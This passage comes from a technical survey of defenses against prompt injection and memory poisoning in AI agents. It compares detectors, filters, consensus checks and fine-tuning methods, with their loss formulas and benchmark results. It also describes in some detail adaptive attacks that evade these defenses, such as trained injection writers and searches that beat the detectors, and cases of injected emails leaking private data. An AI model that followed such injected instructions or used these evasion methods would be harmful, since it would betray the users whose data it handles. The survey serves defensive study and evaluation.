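| Shorten entries | 30% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Label entries by source | 0% | 90% | 84% | 72% |

Piet and colleagues favor blocking writes for an assistant used mostly for recall, and storing only the user's words for the other two. These figures support the second recommendation well. For recall, though, labels look at least as good, since they lower utility by only one point more than blocking writes does and come with a proof. If the labels do block the third kind of reply, their utility for recall falls to 84%, which some developers would still accept.

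The weights are guesses, because no public dataset shows how people use email assistants with memory. Even the "mostly email" profile gives 30% of its weight to recalling facts from very long ago, which RAG did perfectly with every defense, so all the defenses look less disruptive than they might be for someone who mainly answers email. But a ban on sending in tainted sessions would not affect an assistant that summarizes mail and never sends any.

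### Answering from each memory separately

A developer can also check memories after the program retrieves them. RobustRAG does this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers, so a malicious passage can corrupt only one of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also gives a way to prove that, for some questions, no malicious passage could change the result.

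Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Suppose the program retrieves ten passages, each passage counts as one vote, and an attacker controls one of them. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to answer A and three to answer B, the attacker can raise B to four votes at most, so A is certain to win. If the genuine votes split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so A is not guaranteed to win. In general, an answer is certain to win only if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of malicious ones.

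Free-text answers are harder to handle because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps only those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. If a keyword must appear in two answers, one malicious passage can't introduce a new word, but it can supply the second appearance of a word that one genuine passage also produced. The proof checks every combination of such borderline words and takes the worst resulting answer.

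A second version combines the model's probabilities for the next word instead of its keywords. This preserves more detail in long answers but requires access to those probabilities.

When one passage out of ten was malicious, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of short-answer questions. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the defense. The models were small ones from 2023, so the accuracy figures are dated, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model. Answering took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as usual.

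RobustRAG's guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were malicious. It therefore guarantees nothing when every retrieved passage comes from AgentPoison, as Chen and colleagues objected, although it did reduce that attack's success in the later retest. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a defense against such attackers must also reduce how many malicious passages the search returns.

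Another difficulty is that, while ten web pages may all name the highest mountain, personal memory may hold only one note naming the user's accountant. One false note is then enough to cancel out the true one.

### A-MemGuard's consensus check

*A-MemGuard* has the model explain how each retrieved memory relates to the request, in order to find memories that lead to unusual reasoning. It reduces each explanation to a chain of concepts and discards memories whose chains differ too much from the others. It also saves the rejected chains as "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

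This can catch an entry that looks reasonable by itself but is dangerous in some situations, such as advice to prioritize urgent emails when one of them is a phishing attempt. The method assumes that most of the memory is genuine.

*A-MemGuard*'s claimed reduction of over 95% holds only for the retrieval stage of AgentPoison. In the paper's own tests on the health-records agent, the attack's success at that stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less, while its end-to-end success fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. Against a version of MINJA, the defense cut attack success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o mini. It also lowered that model's normal accuracy on health records from 83% to 71% in one setting, which is more than a minimal loss.

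The end-to-end attack rate was 42% when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight, presumably because more genuine memories could outweigh the poisoned ones.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that defeats A-MemGuard by filling the store with forged entries that agree with one another, which makes the genuine memories the outliers. This requires many successful writes, so it is a greater threat to an agent that saves everything automatically than to one that saves rarely. A-MemGuard's check also needs more than one record to compare, so when *MemForm* (2026) adapted the defense to a different memory design, it had to skip the check whenever there was only one.

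False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in everyday use. *MAFIA* (2026) tested A-MemGuard's published checker against a new attack by an ordinary user of a health-records agent. The checker flagged 72 to 81% of the poisoned memories that the agent retrieved, but also 41 to 48% of the genuine ones. An agent that retrieves four genuine memories would lose nearly two of them on average.

Results on newer models are similar. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), A-MemGuard reduced attack success on MPBench with GPT-5.6 Terra from 26.7% to 13.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations with no attack, from 50.2% to 38.1%. SAFE-Mem's method sets how much authority each sentence of a memory has, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole entry, and it reduced attack success to 2.6%.

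*MemLineage* starts from the source of each memory entry, which it tracks with signed labels and a record of which memories the agent derived from which others. A developer could use A-MemGuard's lessons in addition to these labels, but it is still unclear how much the lessons would add.

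## Detecting injected text and training models to ignore it

Permission checks and memory controls limit the damage after an agent has read hostile text. Berkeley researchers have also worked on ways to keep the text from having any effect, either by deleting it before the model reads it or by training the model to ignore it.

### DataSentinel's gullible detector

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved an older method called known-answer detection. A program tells a separate model to repeat a short random string and ignore the text that follows, which is the document being checked. If the document is an ordinary invoice, the model repeats the string. If it contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model may follow that instead, and the program flags the document because the string is missing.

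This works only when the detecting model falls for the injection. Liu and colleagues, who include Song, therefore trained it to be more gullible than usual, using a simulated contest with an attacker. Write *g* for the detector, *f* for the agent's model, *k* for the random string and *y* for the output the attacker wants. *L* is a loss, which is low when a model's reply is close to the stated text. The two sides take turns:

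attacker: choose a poisoned document *x*′ to minimize *L*(*k*, *g*(*x*′)) + *α* × *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*′))

defender: adjust *g* to minimize −*L*(*k*, *g*(*x*′)) + *β* × *L*(*k*, *g*(*x*))

The attacker looks for text that hijacks the agent but leaves the detector able to repeat the string. The defender trains the detector to fail to repeat the string when it reads such text, but still repeat it when it reads clean documents *x*. The weights *α* and *β* balance the terms. Three rounds were enough, and training took about three hours on one graphics processor.

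DataSentinel raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean texts in the main tests and missed at most 7% of attempts using nine existing attacks. Plain known-answer detection raised false alarms on up to 10% and missed up to 21%. The tests used seven short language tasks, such as spotting spam, and no agents. When the attacker wanted a wrong answer to the user's own task, such as a false verdict on whether a review is positive, an attack tuned to evade DataSentinel got past it 87% of the time.

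### PromptArmor asks a general model

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary commercial model, without training it, to check whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, copy out the injected words. A program then deletes the matching passage, so an assistant can still read the budget figures in an email that also contains an attack. Because models often change spaces and punctuation when copying, the program allows any text between the copied words. It could therefore also delete genuine text if the model skips a sentence.

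The table gives their results on AgentDojo's original 629 pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. False positives are clean tool results the defense flagged, and false negatives are poisoned ones it missed. An attacker's goal counts as achieved if any of four handwritten attacks achieved it.

| Defense | False positives | False negatives | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
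| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

DataSentinel missed almost half of the poisoned results, so its near-perfect scores on short texts did not carry over to agents. GPT-4.1 did very well as a guard, even though attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 agent succeeded more than half the time. Apparently, a model can recognize an injection when asked to look for one and still follow it while doing another task.

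The guard has to be a fairly capable model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of attacks until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When they let it reason first, it missed 76% of attacks instead.

All four attacks use well-known wording, which makes them easy to spot. PromptArmor did much worse on MPBench's memory attacks that looked like ordinary information.

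### How many alarms are false

An error rate of 0.56% sounds negligible, but real attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned and an agent uses PromptArmor with GPT-4.1. For every 10,000 documents:

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.0056 = 56.0

true alarms = 1 × (1 − 0.0013) = 0.9987

There are about 56 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. If one document in 100 were poisoned, the same detector would raise about 6 false alarms for every 10 true ones.

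An agent that reads 1,000 documents a day would raise five or six false alarms a day and encounter a real attack about every ten days. A user who had to review each alarm would soon start dismissing them. PromptArmor avoids this by deleting the flagged text automatically, but the assistant then loses genuine text five or six times a day, and the user may never find out. If errors are independent, a task that involves reading 20 documents would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

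With GPT-4o as the guard, the ratio falls to 7 false alarms for each true one, because GPT-4o's false-positive rate is an eighth of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o misses slightly more attacks, but that hardly affects the ratio. DataSentinel would produce about 20 false alarms for each true one, fewer than PromptArmor with GPT-4.1, even though it misses half of the attacks. The ratio is therefore useful for estimating how much of a nuisance a detector would be, but not how well it protects against attacks.

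These estimates come from a benchmark with only 97 user tasks, and its documents must recur many times in the tests. A real inbox contains many harmless requests and instructions, so the false-positive rate there could be quite different.

### DataFilter rewrites the document

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to remove injected instructions from a document and return the rest. For example, if a user wants a job candidate assessed and the CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate, the filter should return the CV without that instruction.

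The filter also takes the user's request as input, because some documents, such as to-do lists, are useless without their instructions. An early version without this input stopped every AgentDojo attack, but by deleting anything that looked like an instruction.

Wang and colleagues built the training set from about 19,000 public examples, each with a request and a document. They inserted a request from another example at the start, the end or a random point in the document, and used the original document as the correct output. Some examples had no injection, to teach the filter to leave clean text unchanged. Others had documents that stopped abruptly, because early versions of the filter tended to finish incomplete documents with invented text.

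They then compared defenses on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. The last column gives the highest success rate among four handwritten attacks.

| Defense | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 82.5% | 21.8% |

The agent completed two fewer of its 97 tasks with DataFilter and nine fewer with PromptArmor. The drop with PromptArmor is larger than its published false-positive rate would suggest, but Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code was not available. Shi and colleagues reported utility only under attack, where this kind of loss may not show because removing an injection also helps the agent finish its task.

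Both retests found that DataSentinel misses many attacks, but their results differ on false alarms. Wang and colleagues blame false alarms for the drop to 36.6%. That figure is suspect because, in their tests, the agent with DataSentinel completed far more tasks under the simplest attack (63.0%) than with no attack.

DataFilter's low rate of mistakes did not carry over to MPBench, where it raised many false alarms. It also works poorly when the user's message is very long, so the developer may have to extract the actual request first. It offers little protection from a determined attacker, since a search aimed at the filter succeeded 83% of the time.

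### StruQ and SecAlign train the model itself

The training methods come from Wagner's group and were mostly led by Sizhe Chen, who is not the Chen behind AgentPoison. In these methods, a program first puts the trusted request in one marked field and untrusted text in another. Ordinary models largely ignore such marks, so the researchers fine-tune the model, training it further on examples that show what the marks mean.

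One example from the later *Meta-SecAlign* paper can illustrate all of these methods. The request is for a recipe for a named dish, and the data field contains the word "omelette" followed by an injected question about the origins of yoga.

In *StruQ*, Chen and colleagues train the model to produce the right answer, the recipe. With *x* for the poisoned input and *w* for the recipe, the loss is

−log *p*(*w* | *x*)

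Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is not enough. A language model can write an enormous number of different replies, so making the recipe likelier may barely reduce the chance of an essay on yoga. SecAlign therefore also shows the model the wrong answer, *l*, and trains it to prefer *w*. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train models on people's preferences:

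margin = *β* × [log(*p*(*w* | *x*) / *p*₀(*w* | *x*)) − log(*p*(*l* | *x*) / *p*₀(*l* | *x*))]

loss = −log *σ*(margin)

Here *p*₀ is the model before this training, *β* is a constant, usually 0.1, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, relative to the original model. Nobody has to write or rate answers, because the wrong answer to one example is the right answer to the example that supplied the injection.

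On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimized attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. StruQ lowered the model's score for general helpfulness by about 4.5 points, and SecAlign left it unchanged. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign.

The test was narrow, however. The injected instruction was to print one word, and the attack counted as successful only if the reply began with that word. A model that answered the user first and then obeyed the attacker would have passed.

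### Meta SecAlign and the missing user request

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo is often the user's own request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained this way returned a blank reply.

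Meta SecAlign puts the injection before the data in about half of the training examples. It also takes both answers in each example from the model being trained, whereas SecAlign used answers that an outdated model had written for the training dataset. Both changes mattered, since the model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when either one was left out. It completed only 57.7% when trained on answers from GPT-5, probably because the training then also pushed it towards another model's style.

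| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent (tool use), attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP (web use), tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge), correct answers | 67.7% | 65.4% | 67.6% |

SecAlign's attack success rates of zero mean little because the model completes so few tasks. The rise in utility from 59.8% to 84.5% is also a misleading measure of the method, because the original Llama often failed to call a tool or repeated calls in a loop, and the training happened to fix this. With Qwen3.6-27B, which was a better agent before the training, utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. On WASP, the undefended model and Meta SecAlign differ by one task out of 37.

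In the AgentDojo and InjecAgent tests of the Llama models, the user's request was also repeated after each tool result. This repetition is itself a defense, so the low attack rates do not come from the training alone. Progent's developers, who combined Progent with the trained 70B model, measured an attack success rate of 4.8% for the model without Progent.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data seems to help it paraphrase them. When Chen and colleagues asked models to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, Meta SecAlign, which was trained this way, did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original Llama.

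### Two training signals from 2026

Suppose the model gives the omelette recipe and then adds a paragraph about yoga. SecAlign has no good way to use this reply, because it treats each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong. *SecOPD*, from August 2026, scores each token separately. The model answers the poisoned input, and the original model then judges the same reply as if it had seen only "omelette":

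score = log *p*₀(token | clean input) − log *p*(token | poisoned input)

The recipe is about equally likely in both cases and scores near zero. The yoga paragraph makes no sense after a clean input, so its tokens score far below zero and become less likely.

On AgentDojo, SecOPD cut attack success for Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 4.7%, and utility fell from 92.8% to 90.7%. Average utility over seven benchmarks did not change, but the new model sometimes switched to an unrelated problem or garbled the final answer when solving mathematics problems. These errors accounted for 20 of the 46 mathematics problems that only the original model got right.

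In October, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) returned to training on pairs of answers in *SecPO* and changed what the model is compared with. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the original model's behavior on poisoned inputs, which is the behavior the training is meant to remove. SecPO keeps DPO's formula but calculates both *p*₀ terms from the clean input.

Some invented log-probabilities show the effect:

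| | Recipe | Yoga answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, poisoned input | −40 | −20 |
| Original model, clean input | −20 | −80 |
| Model partway through training, poisoned input | −35 | −50 |

DPO margin = 0.1 × [(−35 + 40) − (−50 + 20)] = 3.5

SecPO margin = 0.1 × [(−35 + 20) − (−50 + 80)] = −4.5

The size of each training step is proportional to *σ*(−margin), which is 0.03 for DPO and 0.99 for SecPO, so DPO learns little more from this example while SecPO still trains on it at nearly full strength. An example that never fooled the original model would have similar scores on both inputs, so its training steps would be about the same size under both methods.

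SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, one model proposes injections, another grades the results, and the best of 240 attempts goes into the training data. The resulting Qwen model resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks and completed 90.7% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original model. DTap's harder ready-made attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against SecPO, compared with 45.9% against Meta SecAlign and 50.8% with no defense. The gap between SecPO and Meta SecAlign is even wider when the attacker adapts to the model.

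Results from different papers in this series are hard to compare. Three of them test handwritten attacks against Meta SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B, using the same instruction-following benchmark, and report attack success rates of 2.9%, 6.4% and 28.9%. The model was trained separately for each paper, and the rules for judging success differed.

### What a developer needs

| Defense | Access to the agent's model | Extra work for each document | Training |
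|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Not needed | A call to a small detector | About 3 hours on one processor |
| PromptArmor | Not needed | A call to a capable general model | None |
| DataFilter | Not needed | A call to an 8-billion-parameter filter | None with the released filter |
| StruQ, SecAlign, Meta SecAlign | Weights | None | 7 hours on 8 processors for Meta SecAlign 70B |
| SecPO | Weights | None | 18 hours on 16 processors for an 8B model |

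Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter's extra call adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an AgentDojo task. Most of the computation in SecPO's training goes to searching for attacks, and Chen and colleagues have released the attacks they found. They trained the larger Qwen model in 7 hours on 8 processors by reusing these attacks.

By late 2026, the training methods had advanced the most. Developers can download models trained with Meta SecAlign, SecOPD and SecPO, and SecPO is the natural choice for a new agent on an open model. Developers whose agents run on closed commercial models have to rely on the provider's training, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 with its automated attacker, and can add only a detector or filter.

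All of the training methods assume that the developer knows which text to trust. They do not handle the emailed to-do list, where the user wants the agent to follow instructions from outside. Long-term memory raises the same problem because a program that puts retrieved memories in the system prompt marks any planted instruction in them as trusted. Putting memories in the data field should help, but this cannot be tested with AgentDojo, the agent benchmark used to evaluate all the recent models.

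## Retesting a defense against an attacker who knows it

Most of the low attack success rates reported for detectors and trained models were measured on fixed lists of published attacks. Developers can study these attacks before releasing a defense, and may even train on them. A real attacker can study the defense and then write a new attack, so a low rate shows only that the defense stops the attacks on the list.

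In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked, but their automatic search found a working injection in 75% of cases.

Researchers who study image recognition learned years ago to test a defense against an attacker who knows it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting manipulated images. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defenses are now worse than image researchers' tests were a decade ago, because most reuse old attack text or run a generic search with little computing power.

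### What a defense costs the user

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), including Song, set out a stricter procedure in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They first assess how much a defense impairs ordinary work.

The developers of StruQ and SecAlign had measured that damage with a win rate. A strong model compares two replies to the same prompt, one from the tested model and one from a reference model, and

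win rate = prompts where the judge prefers the tested model's reply / all prompts

The researchers compared their models with text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. The win rates were similar with and without the defenses, so they concluded that the defenses did little harm.

A win rate measured against a weak reference model can hide a large drop in quality. Suppose the reference model's replies score 2 out of 10, the undefended model's score 9, and the defended model's score 5. Both models beat the reference on every prompt and have a win rate of 100%, even though the defense lowered the quality of the model's replies by almost half.

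Jia and colleagues therefore also measure absolute utility, using tasks with known answers:

absolute utility = (1 / *n*) × Σ score(reply, correct answer)

The score is 1 or 0 for a multiple-choice question and a measure of word overlap for a summary. The researchers used 700 examples from seven language tasks, such as spotting spam, and 200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They also recalculated the win rate against the undefended model, so that an equally good model would win about half the time.

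| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Win rate against undefended model | Utility, language tasks | Utility, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| With StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Both defenses did real harm to performance. SecAlign has the higher win rate but the lower score on language tasks, so which defense is worse depends on the measure. The win rate reflects a judge's preference for one reply over another, which is a poor guide to whether either is correct.

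### How a detector can rank well and still fail

The researchers measure a detector's burden on users by its false-positive rate and its effectiveness by its false-negative rate. Some developers report only the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose two clean texts score 0.1 and 0.2, and three poisoned texts score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Every poisoned text scores higher than every clean one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses two of the three attacks, and with a threshold of 0.05 it flags all five texts. A threshold of 0.25 would separate the two groups, but the developer has to choose the threshold before seeing these texts.

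Jia and colleagues found both failures in published detectors. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta, and Attention Tracker checks for signs that the model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an injected one. Each cell gives the result for the language tasks first, then for MMLU.

| Detector | AUC | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.92 / 0.75 | 89% / 84% | 0% / 0% |
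| Attention Tracker | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 69% |

Attention Tracker's developers could lower its threshold to catch the attacks on MMLU, but they would have had no reason to do so in advance, because the detector made no mistakes on the language tasks.

The researchers then searched for injections that would hijack the model and be less likely to trigger Attention Tracker. The detector missed 96% of these on the language tasks and all of them on MMLU. Every injection it missed produced the reply the attacker wanted.

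### StruQ, SecAlign and Instruction Hierarchy

To test StruQ and SecAlign on more than one injected request, Jia and colleagues paired many user tasks with many injected tasks, and scored the replies against the correct answer to the attacker's task:

attack success value = (1 / *n*) × Σ score(reply to poisoned input, answer to injected task)

The researchers call this a value rather than a rate because a summary can earn partial credit. They tried a handwritten attack and GCG, the gradient-guided search, and also adapted both to imitate the private markers that StruQ and SecAlign use to separate instructions from data. Each cell again gives the language tasks first, then MMLU.

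| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Handwritten | Handwritten, adapted | GCG | GCG, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The GCG results are serious, although they come from only 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for MMLU. SecAlign's own paper reported an 8% success rate for the strongest optimized attack it tested.

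The handwritten results are much weaker evidence. Ordinary mistakes could explain the 0.14 on MMLU, which Jia and colleagues treat as a sign that the attack still works to some extent. SecAlign's model gets 66% of MMLU questions wrong without any attack. Each question has four options, so if the scoring compares letters, about a third of those wrong answers would match the attacker's by chance, which alone would give a value of 0.22.

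They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained with Instruction Hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75, close to the model's normal utility of 0.71 and 0.73, so the model did the attacker's task about as well as it would have done the user's.

This test may have been unfair to the method, because the procedure joins the user's instruction and the untrusted data into one prompt. If GPT-4o mini received that prompt as a single message, it had no lower-priority text to ignore. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) put the injection in a tool's output instead. On InjecAgent, which tests a single decision per case, fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini at most 3% of the time, but a model trained to write injections succeeded on 99% of single attempts. On AgentDojo, where tasks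 take more steps, the best fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time and the trained model 62%. Message type may explain part of the earlier result with the handwritten attack, but putting the injection in a tool's output does not protect the model from a better attacker.

### What Meta SecAlign changed

SecAlign's developers later confirmed the loss of utility. In the Meta SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues found an even larger loss on agent tasks and largely removed it by changing the training examples, though they do not present the paper as a reply to the critique.

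The security problem proved harder. The table shows how often GCG succeeded in their own tests.

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Meta SecAlign improves modestly on SecAlign, and the larger model is still easy to attack. Chen and colleagues say that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is not solved. Their later method, SecPO, therefore trains on much stronger attacks.

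### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, attacked 12 defenses:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, which marks outside text; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request; and RPO, which adds optimized wording against jailbreaks.
- **Training:** StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks.
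- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden tests:** DataSentinel, and MELON, which runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls.

All of the researchers' attacks repeat a cycle of proposing some text, scoring the result, keeping what looks promising and trying again. One uses the model's gradients, which the researchers found unreliable. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes attacks. A third has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, much like the search in *Trojan Hippo*. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

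The rewriting search used 80 AgentDojo cases and up to 800 tries per case. The table shows some of the success rates, first for AgentDojo's fixed attack and then for the search.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 5% / 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 4% / 99% |
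| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 4% / 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 64% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack success rate against the two prompting defenses rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under the search. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, so the model probably provided most of the apparent protection. The 95% does not apply to GPT-5 Mini, on which Spotlighting seems to have helped somewhat. PIGuard held up best of the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

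All three Berkeley-linked defenses did badly:

- **Meta SecAlign** fell to the search in 96% of cases. The search needed a median of 37 tries to find a working injection, compared with 14 for the original Llama model, so the training made an attack slower but not much less likely to succeed.
- **StruQ** failed in every case against the trained attacker, whose goal was to make the model print a set phrase.
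- **DataSentinel** also failed in every case. The researchers tried to turn a request to judge a review's sentiment into a spam check, and the reverse. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

People did better than the automatic search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

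Most human attempts still failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. A defense that blocks nearly every casual attempt is useful, but it offers little protection once somebody finds and shares one that gets through.

### A trained attacker against three Berkeley filters

PISmith trains a small language model to write injections by rewarding it when one succeeds. Against a strong defense, almost nothing succeeds at first, so with ordinary training the model soon settles on a few useless phrases. Yin and colleagues reward variety while successes are rare and give those successes extra weight. These two changes raised the attacker's success rate on single attempts against the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model from 5% to 87%.

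They tested other defenses on Qwen3-4B, using 13 sets of questions, search results and long documents. The injections were instructions to, for example, add a phishing link or report a false outage.

| Defense | Utility without attacks | Handwritten attack | PISmith, one try | PISmith, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
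| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

PromptArmor did not hinder PISmith. However, PromptArmor needs a capable checking model, and a handwritten attack worked 58% of the time in this test, far more often than in tests by PromptArmor's developers. The result is therefore clear evidence against the set-up Yin and colleagues used, but weaker evidence about PromptArmor with a strong checking model.

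DataFilter and DataSentinel gave some protection but had serious drawbacks. DataSentinel reduced utility by 19 points, and an attacker with ten tries could still beat it in most cases.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its own models. In a typical test, the user mentions a passport number and later asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker's email has to make the model send that number out through a correctly formed tool call. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so Google develops each injection on one set of conversations and tests it on 500 others. Developing an effective injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

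Google then compared attacks developed against the undefended model with attacks adapted to each of eight defenses. The adapted attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. The original attacks did better in the other eight comparisons, possibly because a defended model gives misleading feedback to the search for new attacks. A failed search is therefore not enough to show that a defense works, and testers should also try the attacks developed against the undefended model.

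Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Old injections that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only these old attacks. The table shows the results of the new attacks they developed, with Gemini 2.0 first and Gemini 2.5 second.

| Search method | Through email | Through a calendar event |
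|---|---|---|
| Tree search with a language model | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
| Attacking model with a critic | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

The paper describes the improvement as an average reduction of about 47%, but the figure is in percentage points. The training almost eliminated the random-token attacks but did much less against fluent text, especially in the calendar test, whose tools Google had left out of the training data.

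Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut the tree search's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. This is good evidence for combining defenses, but it covers a single scenario, and the warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to.

### Whether the attackers were realistic

These attackers often had more information than a stranger sending an email would have. PISmith gives its attacker the user's request and the document around the injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the trained attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper, the rewriting search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

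An attack that takes many queries to develop can still be practical, because the attacker can practice on their own account or on a copy of the assistant, where the victim never sees the failed attempts. PISmith made 15,000 queries during training and then needed only ten per case. Practicing this way is easy with a public product or an open model. It is much harder with a company's private assistant, where the attacker may not know the system prompt, the defense or what employees usually ask.

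Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much computing an attack takes, because a defense that fails after a day of computing is not secure. That standard is right for deciding whether to trust an assistant with bank details, but less useful for predicting how many attacks will succeed in practice, since cost, rate limits and the risk of discovery all deter attackers. The published success rates are better read as estimates of what a well-prepared attacker can achieve than as forecasts.

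### A procedure for adaptive testing

An assessor can combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down what the attacker knows, what feedback they get and how many tries they have. In at least one test, the attacker should know exactly how the defense works.
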